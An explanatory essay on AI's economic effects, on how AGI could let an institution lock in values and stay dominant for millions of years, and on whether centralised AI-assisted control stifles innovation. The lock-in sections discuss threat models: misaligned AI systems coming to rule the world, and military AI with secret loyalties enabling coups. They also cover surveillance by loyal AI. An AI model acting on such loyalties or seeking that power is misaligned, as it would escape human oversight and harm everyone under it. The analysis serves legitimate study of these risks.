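C₀ is spending that doesn't depend on income, and m is the share of any extra income that people spend. At first, workers receive 60% of income and spend 90% of any extra income, while owners spend 20% of theirs. That makes m 0.62, and with C₀ at 38, output is 100. AI then cuts the workers' share to 5%, which lowers m to 0.235. Prices fall by 30%, but people already have most of what they want, so C₀ rises only to 40. Output drops to about 52.

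This formula predicts a fall in output too readily. If the workers' share fell from 60% to 50% and C₀ stayed at 38, output would drop to 84. Sachs and Kotlikoff cite a fall of nearly ten percentage points in labour's share of American income since the early 1980s, yet American output kept growing. Other spending or investment evidently offset the effect of the lower share.

The simple version has no investment, so whatever owners save is never spent. Normally, extra saving pushes interest rates down until firms want to borrow and invest it. Imas therefore adds investment but sets a minimum interest rate, since savers can hold cash instead of lending at a loss. In his example, investment would have to rise from 15% of output to more than 50% to keep output at 100. If firms won't invest that much even at the minimum rate, output falls to about 37 and the capital stock shrinks by a similar proportion.

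### Owners who want more

Both mechanisms depend on what owners do with their money, but they require opposite behaviour. In the saving models, the owners are old people who spend too much and leave no capital behind, a shortage that would disappear if they saved and reinvested their profits. In the demand model, owners spend too little, and spending their profits would end the shortage of customers. An economy could have both problems at different times, but the two arguments can't simply be added together.

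If owners reinvest, the saving models' assumption that only wages pay for new capital fails. In *Automation Technology, Economic Growth, and Income Distribution in an Economy with Dynasties*, Sasaki models workers and capitalists as separate groups that plan their saving differently. Workers' stock of traditional capital stays constant however patient they are, so lasting accumulation would have to come from the capitalists, who could get much richer.

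In the demand model, reinvestment can sustain demand only if there are enough projects worth funding. Machines that build machines could absorb a great deal of saving, as in the models of full automation, but owners who wanted no more goods would need another reason to build those machines. They might want power, scientific discoveries or more wealth. If they invested for these reasons, the assumption that firms invest only to serve consumers would not hold.

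Another assumption is that owners already have all they want, which new products could make false. Imas mentions air travel, cosmetic surgery and video games as things earlier generations didn't know they would buy, and suggests that AI could add life extension to the list. In his example, C₀ would have to roughly double, from 38 to 76.5, to keep output at 100. That is a large increase, but AI capable of replacing nearly all workers would presumably also invent many new things for rich people to buy.

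Lower prices help less. Imas notes that the price of artificial light fell by a factor of 40,000 between 1800 and the 1990s, while the amount people used rose by less. A reader replied that use per person had still risen about 13,000-fold. If that is roughly right, people wanted far more light even as they spent less on it, and they could spend the savings on other things. This is evidence against the assumption that consumption soon reaches a limit. But cheap goods don't help someone with no income, because energy, land and materials would still cost something. In the saving models, wages are already measured in goods, so a general fall in prices changes nothing. Only cheaper capital would help, because the same savings would buy more of it.

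### Public funds and taxes

The government can also replace lost wage income by owning some of the capital, which drops the assumption that private savers own all of it. Sachs and Kotlikoff add a one-off tax to their example that takes 0.25 of the old generation's 1.13 machines when productivity jumps. The government keeps these machines in a fund, replaces them as they wear out, and pays the remaining profit to the young. Every generation ends up better off than before the innovation. The resulting larger stocks of machines and skills give final output of about 81 under their production function, compared with 22.66 without the fund. If the fund also reinvested part of its profit, output could keep growing.

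A robot tax helps much less than a public fund. Gasteiger and Prettner model a tax on robot use whose proceeds go to workers. The tax encourages firms to use more traditional machines. Up to a point, this policy raises wages and saving, but output per worker changes by well under 1% in their simulations, and lasting growth doesn't return. Workers spend part of the money and consume the rest in old age, so the tax doesn't create the permanent stock of capital that a public fund would.

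Imas prefers a fund that gives every citizen a share they can't sell. Its dividends would support demand by giving people money to spend, and its investments would maintain the capital stock. Alaska already pays its residents dividends from such a fund, financed by oil revenue. The fund would need to pay out enough to help people without wages while keeping enough to grow.

Imas concludes that AI probably won't shrink the economy, partly because voters would demand help long before output collapsed. Imas therefore rejects the models' assumption that institutions stay the same while wages disappear. But the argument assumes that people whose work no longer matters to the economy would still have enough political power to get what they demand.

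## How AI could make values and institutions permanent

If people lose their political power along with their jobs, whoever keeps that power could become very hard to remove. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make the much larger claim that people could use AGI to build an institution that pursues almost any values they choose for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

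For this to work, the institution would have to be able to:

- store a detailed account of its values without losing any of it
- build AI systems that act on those values
- notice and correct any system whose values drift
- stop everyone else from disrupting it, once it is dominant.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are confident about storage and protection from disruption, but less certain about building loyal AI and preventing drift. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, though the estimate they treat as fairly robust is a probability of at least 20%. They assess feasibility but say little about whether anyone would want to build such an institution, and they allow that almost nobody might want to.

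### Storing values

Written laws and scriptures preserve only a small part of what their authors thought. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never imagined. An AGI could spend years discussing difficult cases with an institution's founders and then judge new cases as they would have. If scientists learn to copy a human brain into software, the founders could answer for themselves. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court.

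Such a mind would be a very large computer file, and stored bits occasionally flip from 0 to 1 or back. The simplest protection is to store several copies of each bit and regularly reset them all to the majority value. In an online discussion of Forethought's paper, Finnveden calculated how many copies would preserve a petabyte (a million gigabytes) for a billion years. The calculation assumes that each bit has a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping each day and that the computer resets the copies daily.

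| Copies of each bit | What causes an error | Outcome after a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A single flip | Each bit has a 0.4% chance of never having flipped |
| 3 | Two flips on the same day | About two million wrong bits |
| 5 | Three flips on the same day | 99.99% chance of no errors at all |

If each copy has a daily chance p of flipping, the chance that three of five flip on the same day is about 10 × p³. Because p is so small, each extra pair of copies makes errors billions of times rarer.

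Fires and earthquakes can destroy a whole computer, so Finnveden's scheme also stores the file at five sites. If each site has a 0.1% chance of failing on any day and engineers replace failed sites within a day, there is a 99.96% chance that at least one site survives throughout. The institution then needs 25 times the original storage. The economist Philip Trammell asked whether so much redundancy would weaken a civilisation that had competitors. Finnveden answered that only a few crucial files, such as the minds of the main decision-makers, would need that much redundancy.

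These figures assume that failures are independent. If wars that destroyed all five sites happened once every hundred million years on average, the file would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting a billion years, however many copies of each bit each site kept. Redundancy protects the file from decay, but the institution would have to control its enemies to protect it from deliberate attack.

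### Building AI that acts on them

Alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their builders intend, remains unsolved. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman wrote in 2023 that people understood less about controlling advanced AI than about controlling other people. They still expect the problem to be solvable with enough time and effort. Developers can test an AI system in thousands of simulated emergencies, and may learn to read its goals from its internal computations.

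Lock-in also requires only a fairly easy kind of alignment. Human-level AI would be enough, so nobody would have to control a superhuman system. A dominant institution could ban unaligned AIs that would compete with its own, which would give it room to use slow and expensive safety methods. The AI's values would only have to be close to the founders'. A ruler might well prefer to leave power to an AI that shared most of his views and never needed a successor, rather than to a long line of heirs.

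This reasoning works better after an institution has become dominant than before, because countries or companies racing to build AGI might not have time for slow methods. A reader pointed out that many people concerned about AI expect alignment to fail. Finnveden responded by quoting Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists, who also thinks alignment is possible in principle but worries that developers will have too little time and no second chance.

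The future could be locked in even if alignment fails. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that if people deploy AGI widely without solving alignment, misaligned AI systems are more likely to end up ruling the world than to leave human politics as it is. AI could also turn out to be reliable enough for most jobs but not for sole command of an army, in which case rulers would still need people they could trust.

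### Catching drift

Even a perfectly stored mind has to learn about a changing world, and learning can change what it wants. If an AI system kept its goals in a separate file, protecting that file would prevent this, but its goals may instead be spread across many habits and intuitions, as human values seem to be.

An institution could limit this risk by often resetting its systems to an earlier state that it had tested thoroughly. For an important decision, it could start up many fresh copies of the original mind, give them the facts in different orders, and let them argue and vote. An AI engineer that needed months to design something could work under copies of itself that had spent much less time on the problem, and that had to approve each design. (If such systems can suffer, treating them this way could be a moral catastrophe, a question that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman raise and set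 aside.)

Robin Hanson doubts that long life brings stable values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his reply to MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he observes that cities, firms and nations outlive their members, yet their values change greatly. Software can last forever too, but it "consistently rots". In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson explains that as programmers keep patching a program to suit new hardware and new customers, its parts become entangled and each further change is harder, until starting again is easier. Legal systems become entangled in a similar way.

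Resetting an AI system deals with only part of this objection, because it would keep the system loyal but could leave it badly suited to the world a thousand years later. The institution could build a new system from scratch, as software companies do, but it would then have to solve alignment again. Unless it gets better at alignment, the risk of failure could become serious over thousands of replacements.

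The computer scientist Wei Dai raised a more specific problem in the same discussion. In his example, a civilisation of AI systems is devoted to producing as much pleasure as possible, and one of them finds an apparently convincing argument for a design that would produce twice as much from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but a flaw in reasoning that all the systems share stops them from noticing, so they adopt the design and begin producing something other than pleasure. A majority vote wouldn't prevent this, because every voter has the same flaw.

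Finnveden answered that a civilisation could be "unreasonably conservative", with most AI systems doing narrow jobs, a few working on technology, and none doing anything resembling ethics or philosophy. Finnveden called this possible but a bad idea. Dai doubted that anyone could separate technology from philosophy that cleanly, since using a new technology safely often raises philosophical questions. He added that how much lock-in would waste might matter more than whether it is feasible. Few people would choose to lock in values if the only way to do so wasted 99% of what the universe could offer.

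Moral reflection could also bring different institutions to the same conclusions. If there are moral truths that careful thinkers eventually find, an institution that kept reflecting would reach them whatever its founders believed. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that their claim about a wide variety of lasting values would then apply only to institutions that refused to examine certain questions. This would remove little of the danger, because the regimes people most fear are the kind that ban awkward questions.

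### Staying dominant

The remaining premise is that an institution that already has unchallenged military and economic power could keep that power. Natural disasters are a smaller threat than one might expect. Toby Ord, whom Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite, estimates that a natural catastrophe has about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of ending human civilisation. At that rate, a civilisation has only about a 37% chance of lasting a million years. But the worst asteroid impacts and eruptions do most of their global damage by blocking sunlight and killing crops, and an AI civilisation with nuclear power doesn't need crops.

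People could do more harm to the institution than asteroids. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that, in the extreme case, it could assign each person a loyal AI to watch them all the time. They roughly estimate that renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching one person would cost about $88,000 a year, and watching eight billion would cost several times the world's annual output. But the price of computing has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. After a 300-fold fall, watching each person would cost about $290 a year. Much less surveillance might be enough, because the institution would mainly need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival army, or from leaving to settle space on their own.

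Like the models of full automation, this part of the argument assumes that AI can do every essential task, so people can't bring the institution down by refusing to work. If it still needs engineers or soldiers for even a few of those tasks, they can strike. The weak links that hold back growth, which are the tasks AI can't do, could therefore also hold back lock-in. They may limit a regime less than an economy, because a regime depends on fewer tasks. It has to control weapons, communications and power stations, but it doesn't need services such as haircuts to stay in power.

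An institution also has to become dominant first, and one route is a coup with the help of AI. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), also by MacAskill, summarises three ways this could happen. Military AI systems could be loyal to a leader personally instead of to the state. They could have secret loyalties. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that excels at strategy, hacking or weapons design. Rules requiring AI to obey the law, and military AI from several competing suppliers, would make all three harder.

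Dominance could also come without a coup. If AI systems rapidly improve themselves, a country with a small lead might soon be far ahead of the rest. The first country to exploit the solar system could have about a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and might outgrow its rivals without fighting them. MacAskill thinks a single power or coalition is reasonably likely to become dominant in the decades after AGI.

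Hanson is sceptical of such a sudden takeover and thinks MacAskill's book offers no other convincing route to one. Immortal beings could keep competing, as bacteria do. If no one wins, competition may determine which values spread. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has argued that good values could be at a disadvantage in this competition even after alignment is solved. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect this pressure to weaken if AI systems with very different goals are equally good at fighting and making money. Competition would then stop favouring particular values, so it could continue without changing them.

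Rival governments could still bring about lock-in if they reach an agreement. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that getting governments to agree would be much harder than paying for stability, but AI might help with this too. Two governments could design their armies' AI systems to enforce a treaty between them and inspect each other's systems to check, so neither would have to trust the other's promises. Inspection would require being able to tell what an AI system's goals really are, which engineers can't yet do reliably.

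Hanson has also questioned whether a world government would last. Older firms tend to grow more slowly, empires rise and fall, and a study he cites found that ancient states became more likely to collapse as they aged. A world government might decay too. But in *Beware Competent World Govt*, he worries that a new system of government could make a world state competent, a possibility he had overlooked. His example is futarchy, his own proposal that citizens vote on goals while betting markets pick the policies most likely to achieve them. A competent world government that aimed to preserve itself and keep its residents content might block every rival for a very long time. Hanson is writing about betting markets, but skilled AI administrators could plausibly make a world government competent too.

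### Why earlier regimes fell

No government has lasted close to a million years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider this weak evidence against their claim, because AGI could remove the main causes of collapse.

Many regimes fell to outsiders. The Allies destroyed Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years, and Spanish invaders and their local allies overthrew the Aztec empire after about a century. Outsiders can also change a society without conquering it. Japan had almost given up guns before an American fleet arrived in 1853 and gave the Japanese government a reason to rearm. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. A world government would have no outsiders to fear or envy. AGI could make such a government much easier to run, though it would not create one.

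A ruler's death can also bring change, since the successor may have different ideas. Caplan thinks succession was the main cause of change in communist ideology in the Soviet Union and China. In a 2005 Econlib post, he wrote that a totalitarian state has to expose its future leaders to the outside world or fall behind its rivals, but that this exposure weakens their faith in its ideology. He therefore feared any technology that would solve the succession problem, and any political movement towards world government.

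If rulers stopped ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer, according to an analysis by Anders Sandberg that was unpublished when Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cited it. A dictator's death may also change little. *When Dictators Die* (2016), an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, reported that 11 of the world's 55 dictators were at least 69, but predicted that the systems they had built would usually survive them.

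An extra four years would lengthen the average dictator's rule by about a third, to about 16 years. If the risk of losing power were constant, that would mean a risk of about 6% a year and a 1 in 500 chance of lasting a century. But the average is a poor guide to the most secure rulers. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Caplan gave an 80% chance that an immortal Stalin would still be ruling Russia, which Sandberg disputes. Caplan's estimate implies a risk of only about 0.3% a year. Even at that rate, Stalin would have roughly a 1 in 20 chance of lasting a thousand years. Ending ageing would make a long dictatorship more likely, but an extremely long one would also need protection from coups, wars and revolts.

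New technology has also changed which values succeed. Farming brought people together in larger groups and favoured hierarchy over equality, and the printing press helped Protestantism to spread. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman doubt that an invention could displace an institution that was already dominant and controlled as many loyal AI systems as it wanted. An advantage big enough to decide a contest between equals would still be too small for a powerless faction to win.

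Finally, many regimes fell to coups or revolutions. A coup usually succeeds because soldiers join it or stand aside. If loyal AI systems replaced soldiers and police, the regime would no longer depend on people who could desert, and rebels would have to defeat those systems in open conflict. This is probably the most important change AGI could make, because every past ruler has depended on other people's obedience.

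### Citizens designed to agree

MacAskill adds several mechanisms that could each make it easier for the people in power today to control the values of future generations, even without mass surveillance.

Immortality could prolong one person's rule, and copying minds could also make a coup much less likely. MacAskill suggests that if Stalin had been able to copy his mind into software, he could have filled the Politburo, the army and the police with copies of himself. Identical copies might still fight over which of them was in charge.

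Rulers could also design their successors and subjects. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and parents might eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator would then not need to spy on citizens, because they would be designed to approve of the regime. The same technology could preserve values in a democracy. If moral views improve partly because each generation starts afresh, parents who made sure their children agreed with them could unintentionally end that process.

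People might also alter their own minds. With a good enough understanding of how minds work, a religious believer could make themselves unable to doubt their religion, and a party member could make their loyalty permanent. Social pressure might lead many ordinary people to make similar changes, for example by making themselves unable to sympathise with views their community finds abhorrent. MacAskill worries about this mainly if the people who do it also hold power for a very long time.

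If defence dominance lasted, holding territory would always be much easier than conquering it. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage until attackers found ways to overcome it. In space, the distances between stars might make this advantage permanent. Whoever first claimed a star system could then keep it, and the original division of the galaxy would largely determine who held power from then on. One commenter on Carlsmith's argument guessed that there is about an 80% chance that space favours defenders. MacAskill calculates that minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output could send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way at close to the speed of light, so the division might happen soon after AI could build such spacecraft.

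### Buying time

An institution could become permanent even if it were not perfectly stable at first. MacAskill imagines a world government that can make itself secure for 10 years, then uses that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity" because the regime secures future years faster than they pass.

Suppose a regime's first period in power lasts ten years, each later period is twice as long as the one before, and the regime has a 10% chance of falling in each. Its chance of surviving 17 periods, or 1.3 million years, is 0.9^17, about 17%, though it still falls eventually. If the risk instead halves with each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the regime has about an 81% chance of never falling. A modest start can therefore lead to very long rule, but only if surviving each period makes the next, longer one at least as safe. MacAskill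 argues that this could happen but doesn't show that it would.

*Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) describes the same process working in a better direction. A leading country might pause its most advanced AI development for a month, use the time to decide whether it needed longer, and extend the pause as often as necessary. A reader, Jacob Watts, objected that the two cases differ because a dictator wants power throughout, while people who stop to think may change their minds about whether to continue. He also noted that a series of ever longer temporary constitutions could itself be a gradual form of lock-in.

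### How growth makes lock-in easier

Fast growth makes stability more affordable. Suppose that guarding against every threat costs a fixed amount, equal to 10% of today's world output. After 20 years of growth at 30% a year, the same protection would cost about 0.05% of output. People who already had every comfort might gladly pay that. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that people who always want more resources would have a reason to pay too. Nearly all resources are in space and will be used far in the future, so these people would care a great deal about who controls them then.

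Rapid AI-driven progress could also bring immortality, designed minds and space travel within years or decades of each other, before societies had decided how to use any of them. The speed of change would frighten those in power, too. If AI made political and military change ten times faster, a leader could live through four centuries' worth of upheaval in 40 years. Leaders who only wanted to survive might need constant surveillance and automated armies. Once they had paid for these, making the system last much longer might cost little more.

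The same fear could lead political leaders to slow growth. In Forethought's essay on improving the future, MacAskill argues that an economy doubling every six months would threaten leaders as well as everyone else. American and Chinese leaders might therefore both prefer to slow down, as long as each could see the other slowing too.

If progress continued to technological maturity, almost no new inventions would be left to upset the political order. MacAskill expects disruption to decline before then, as inventions become rarer and AI gets better at predicting their effects. Growth would therefore be most dangerous to a regime while it was under way and would help it most after invention had ended.

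A regime could also reach that quiet period early by ending research, which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think would make its values easier to preserve. Hanson's objection about rot would be weaker too, since old software lasts much longer when nothing around it changes. But a country with rivals would fall behind if it stopped inventing, which is half of Caplan's dilemma for totalitarian states. Deliberate stagnation is safe only for an institution that is already dominant, so a regime could first use fast growth to defeat its rivals and then give growth up.

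### From possible to likely

There is much less evidence on whether any of this will happen. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that if a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a state it will never leave, it will eventually enter one. At 0.1% a year, the chance is 63% after a thousand years and over 99% after five thousand. MacAskill similarly compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles. Both arguments assume that permanent states exist and that the chance of entering one doesn't fall towards zero. Neither implies that a society will enter one soon.

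In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill estimates that the variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking over. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. In a simplified case where the future will be either good or bad and the odds today are even, a fall of a third would be like an informed observer in 2100 being about 79% confident which it will be. That would be an unusually large change for one century, but most of the uncertainty would remain. The estimate is MacAskill's personal judgement, not the result of a model or data set.

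Rulers have often tried to entrench themselves and suppress rival beliefs, and MacAskill sees no reason they would stop once they have better tools. People with admirable aims could also be tempted to lock in their values, because leaving the future open can seem reckless if a fascist movement might one day take power.

Some kinds of permanence might be good. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that people may want to make basic human rights permanent, or to build institutions that only a democratic vote or moral reflection can change. Some lasting protection might even be necessary to prevent a worse lock-in later. MacAskill's book proposes a long period of reflection before humanity makes any irreversible choices. Hanson fears that this could itself cause lock-in, because a body strong enough to enforce the reflection and limit competition between nations would be strong enough to impose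 its own values.

MacAskill is wary of permanence too. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), he argued against locking in today's best guesses, which may contain mistakes nobody can yet see. He also said a coalition of democracies would be safer than any single power building superintelligent AI, and he favours laws and institutions that expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution to lapse after 19 years. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began under interim agreements. Its members started negotiating permanent terms after five years, and those terms took effect four years later. MacAskill thinks the temporary arrangement helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. An expiry date doesn't fully answer Hanson, because a body strong enough to govern the world might also be strong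 enough to ignore it. But it would give people a fixed date to object.

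## Whether centralised control stops innovation

A government that nobody could remove might also be bad at innovation, in which case lock-in would lead to stagnation. Critics of central control expect this because planners lack the knowledge they need, try too few things, and block inventions that threaten them. All three arguments predate modern AI, and AI weakens some more than others.

### One decision-maker and tight prescription

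AI-assisted rule could have two features that people often confuse. Under centralised governance, one body decides which technologies, experiments and ways of life to allow. Under tight prescription, AI systems predict what people will do and then direct them so closely that hardly anyone does anything else. Some people call such a society "super-deterministic", though the term isn't established and is unrelated to "superdeterminism" in physics, which is an idea about quantum measurements.

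Detailed control over what people do does not require a central government. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) describes how the American cookie chain Mrs. Fields ran its shops in the 1980s through a computer system at headquarters. The system told staff when to mix dough, which cookies to push, and when to hand out free samples. Shop managers carried out the plan but had no part in making it. Customers could still buy their cookies elsewhere, and a rival chain could try a different plan. Conversely, a world government could keep a veto over a few dangerous technologies and leave people alone in everything else.

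### What planners can't know

In the 1920s and 1930s, economists argued over whether a socialist government could run an economy efficiently. Ludwig von Mises thought it could not, because without private owners, factories and machines would have no real market prices. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner answered that a planning board could set the prices if it had enough information. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) replied that no board could ever have that information.

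Much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place. A shipper knows which steamers are sailing half empty, and a foreman knows which machine is standing idle. Statistics can't pass this on to a planner, because statisticians have to lump together goods whose differences in location and quality may matter for the decision. Prices do the job with less effort. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and thousands of users economise on it, though few know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin.

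Hayek thought that economic problems arise only when something changes, so planning should be hardest where technology changes fastest. But he granted that a body of well-chosen experts might have the best command of scientific knowledge, although somebody would still have to choose them. By his reasoning, a central body with many AI researchers could keep making scientific discoveries, but it would have more trouble finding out who could use the discoveries, and for what.

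Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI undermines Hayek's case in two ways. It can turn know-how that used to exist only in people's heads into data that anyone can copy, and it lets a headquarters process far more data than any group of managers could.

Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafés in a chain. Each decides how much effort to put into the business, and they bargain over the proceeds afterwards. A manager who owns her café can still earn something if the bargaining fails, so she has more reason to learn what her neighbourhood likes. If nobody else can acquire that knowledge, the managers should own the cafés, as Hayek would have said. If AI lets headquarters copy it, central ownership is certain to be better when

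c > 1 + 3v

Here c is the factor by which running the cafés together multiplies the return on effort, and v is the fraction of the return that a manager could get without headquarters. If v is 0.2, c has to be above 1.6.

For a chain of N cafés whose headquarters can keep track of only K, the condition becomes

c > (N/K) × (1 + v(N+1)/(N−1))

With 100 cafés and v still at 0.2, a headquarters that can follow ten of them needs c to be above 12, while one that can follow all 100 needs it to be above only about 1.2. In theory, then, better information processing can cut the required c to about a tenth.

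The model is less useful for studying innovation, because effort in it improves a known business and nobody discovers that the chain should sell something else. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that local decisions may be better during turbulence or innovation, and that people with less bargaining power may invest less in their own skills. AI could copy everything the managers know today and leave them with little reason to learn anything new.

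Their evidence comes mostly from retailing, where the four largest American firms' market share rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. This fits the claim that information technology favours large organisations, but large retailers still compete with each other. They also buy and sell at market prices, from which headquarters can learn what its goods are worth to other people. The planner of a whole economy would have to work out those values without market prices.

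AI could also spread knowledge away from the centre. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, notes that much of a restaurant chain's know-how is already at headquarters. With good enough AI, the owner of a single restaurant could forecast demand and manage stock as well as a chain does, and might not need the chain. By late 2024 about 40% of American adults under 65 were using generative AI, so access was already wide. Goldfarb also questions whether a model of firms supports conclusions about command economies. Both criticisms seem right. AI could support either central or dispersed control, and a government that wanted central control would have to restrict access to AI as well as use it.

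Khaleej Times' *Would AI-enabled communism work?* takes the harder line that not even an all-powerful language model could cope with dispersed knowledge, since by Hayek's account such knowledge can't enter into statistics. This goes too far, because an AI system can also read messages, watch camera footage and ask people questions. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University makes the more modest objection that developers train statistical models to do well on average, which leaves them worse at rare cases, and that the models may give no warning when a case is new. Better AI will probably shrink this weakness. But no system can record what hasn't happened yet, and people often learn whether they want a thing only by using it, so somebody has to be allowed to try new things.

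### Fewer independent trials

Suppose the quality of each new design is a random draw from a normal distribution (a bell curve), so about one design in six is more than one standard deviation above the mean. The expected quality of a single design is the mean. The best of ten will be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean on average, and the best of a hundred 2.51. A society that tries a hundred designs and keeps the best can therefore expect a much better result than a society that tries one.

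These figures assume that the trials are independent. If one body chooses all of them, they are likely to share its assumptions and to fail together. Let ρ be the correlation between any two trials. Each result then combines luck that all the trials share with luck of its own:

result = √ρ × shared luck + √(1−ρ) × own luck

Shared luck moves every trial up or down by the same amount, so picking the best trial gains nothing from it. The expected gain is √(1−ρ) times what independent trials would give.

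| Correlation between trials | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.54 | 2.51 |
| 0.5 | 1.09 | 1.77 |
| 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

At a correlation of 0.5, a hundred trials are worth about 16 independent ones. At 0.9 they are worth fewer than three.

The normal distribution may understate the loss, because a few inventions seem to be worth far more than all the rest. A common model for such outcomes is the Pareto distribution. With its exponent set to 2, the best of ten trials is worth about 2.8 times the average trial, and the best of a hundred about 8.9 times. Each tenfold increase in trials then roughly triples the value of the best one, whereas under the normal distribution each tenfold increase adds less than the one before.

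But trials don't need separate owners to be independent. A planner could give a hundred AI teams different starting assumptions and forbid them to consult each other. It could also avoid the waste of competing firms all pursuing the same fashionable idea. If it could design two trials to have exactly opposite results, the better result would be expected to fall 0.80 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.56 for two independent trials. However, teams built from one AI model may share its blind spots, like the AI voters in Wei Dai's example who all miss the same mistake.

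The planner would also have to pay for projects it believed were mistaken, and then recognise any that succeeded. If its judgement has a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, it gets only half the gain it would get with perfect judgement. A hundred independent trials would then yield 1.25 standard deviations, less than ten trials with perfect judgement. Investors and customers make mistakes too, but an inventor whom one investor turns down can go to another. This problem hardly arises for a country that is catching up, since other countries have already found out what works. That difference fits the historical claim in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (Frey, 2025) that central bureaucracies are good at exploiting known technologies and decentralised systems are better at pioneering new ones.

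Progress would continue under centralised control, but much more slowly. Suppose that each year's designs are variations on the best existing one, and that society keeps the old design unless a new one beats it. One trial a year then brings an average gain of 0.40 standard deviations, because a failed design does no harm beyond the trial itself. A hundred independent trials a year bring an average gain of 2.51, so moving from a hundred trials to one would cut the pace of progress by about 84%.

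AI systems that prescribe every step of a job would damage innovation in a different way, by ending unofficial trials. Many improvements begin when a nurse or a machinist does a job in a way that nobody authorised, and without these trials only official research is left. The systems would also learn less about people's preferences, because people who always follow a recommendation don't show what they would have chosen themselves.

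### Rulers who fear what they might allow

Inventions can cause rulers to lose power. Railways and factories made industrialists rich and filled cities with workers, and both groups could threaten a monarch. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) modelled when the fear of losing power leads a ruler to block new technology.

In each period the ruler either allows or blocks a technology that multiplies output by a. Citizens then decide whether to replace the ruler. The cost of replacement, relative to output, varies randomly within half a unit of an average, which is μ if the ruler allowed the technology and γμ if the ruler blocked it. A high μ means the ruler has a large advantage over rivals. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that γ is at least one, because new technology creates turbulence that can wipe out part of this advantage.

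A new ruler always adopts the technology. If the old ruler has already allowed it, citizens gain no extra output from a change, so they make one only when the cost turns out to be negative, for instance because the ruler is incompetent. If the ruler has blocked it, a change brings them a gain of a − 1, and they accept any cost below that. The ruler's chances of keeping power are therefore

½ + μ after allowing the technology

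½ + γμ − (a − 1) after blocking it

where anything above one counts as certainty. Since the ruler takes a fixed share of output in tax, holding power is worth a times as much with the new technology. The ruler blocks it if the chance of survival after blocking is more than a times the chance after allowing it.

The table works this out for a technology that raises output by 10%, with γ set to 2.

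| Ruler's advantage (μ) | Chance of keeping power after allowing | After blocking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | Allows |
| 0.1 | 60% | 60% | Allows |
| 0.3 | 80% | 100% | Blocks |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | Allows |

Rulers with strong rivals allow the technology because they need growth to survive, and rulers who can't lose power allow it because they collect the extra tax. Only rulers in between, with μ from about 0.17 to 0.41, block it. Citizens can't pay these rulers to allow it, because nobody would believe a promise to keep paying a ruler who had lost power.

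Outside threats make blocking the technology less attractive to a ruler. If a backward country is more likely to be invaded, allowing the technology also improves the ruler's chance of fending off an invasion. In the same example, a serious threat narrows the range in which the ruler blocks to between about 0.26 and 0.33. Russia's rulers resisted railways and industry, but changed their minds after losing the Crimean War.

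A world government would face no invasion, so it would lose this reason to innovate. Whether it blocked new technology would then depend on how secure it was at home. If loyal AI systems made it impossible to overthrow, as the argument for AGI-enforced institutions supposes, μ would be high and the model predicts that the government would allow new technology. A world government that still feared a revolt would be the worst case for growth. In the row where μ is 0.3, a ruler who blocks technology is certain to keep power, so technology stops improving. In milder cases, rulers who block it sometimes lose power, and their successors let technology advance.

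The size of the economic gain also matters. A ruler would block a technology that doubled output only if blocking it more than doubled the chance of staying in power. AI-driven growth on that scale would tempt even an insecure government to allow it. But Acemoglu and Robinson find that blocking is more likely when holding office also brings income that new technology doesn't increase, such as feudal dues. A ruler who wanted power for its own sake, or who cared mainly about preserving a creed, would probably behave the same way, because extra output would add little to what that ruler valued.

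The historical evidence is suggestive. In 1860, industrial output per person was 64 in Britain, 11 in Austria-Hungary and 8 in Russia, on an index where Britain in 1900 is 100. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute part of the gap to how secure each country's landowners and monarchs felt. They call such interpretations speculative, and nobody has measured μ for any of these governments. Knowing that Britain's landowners accepted industry also makes it easy to conclude that they must have felt safe.

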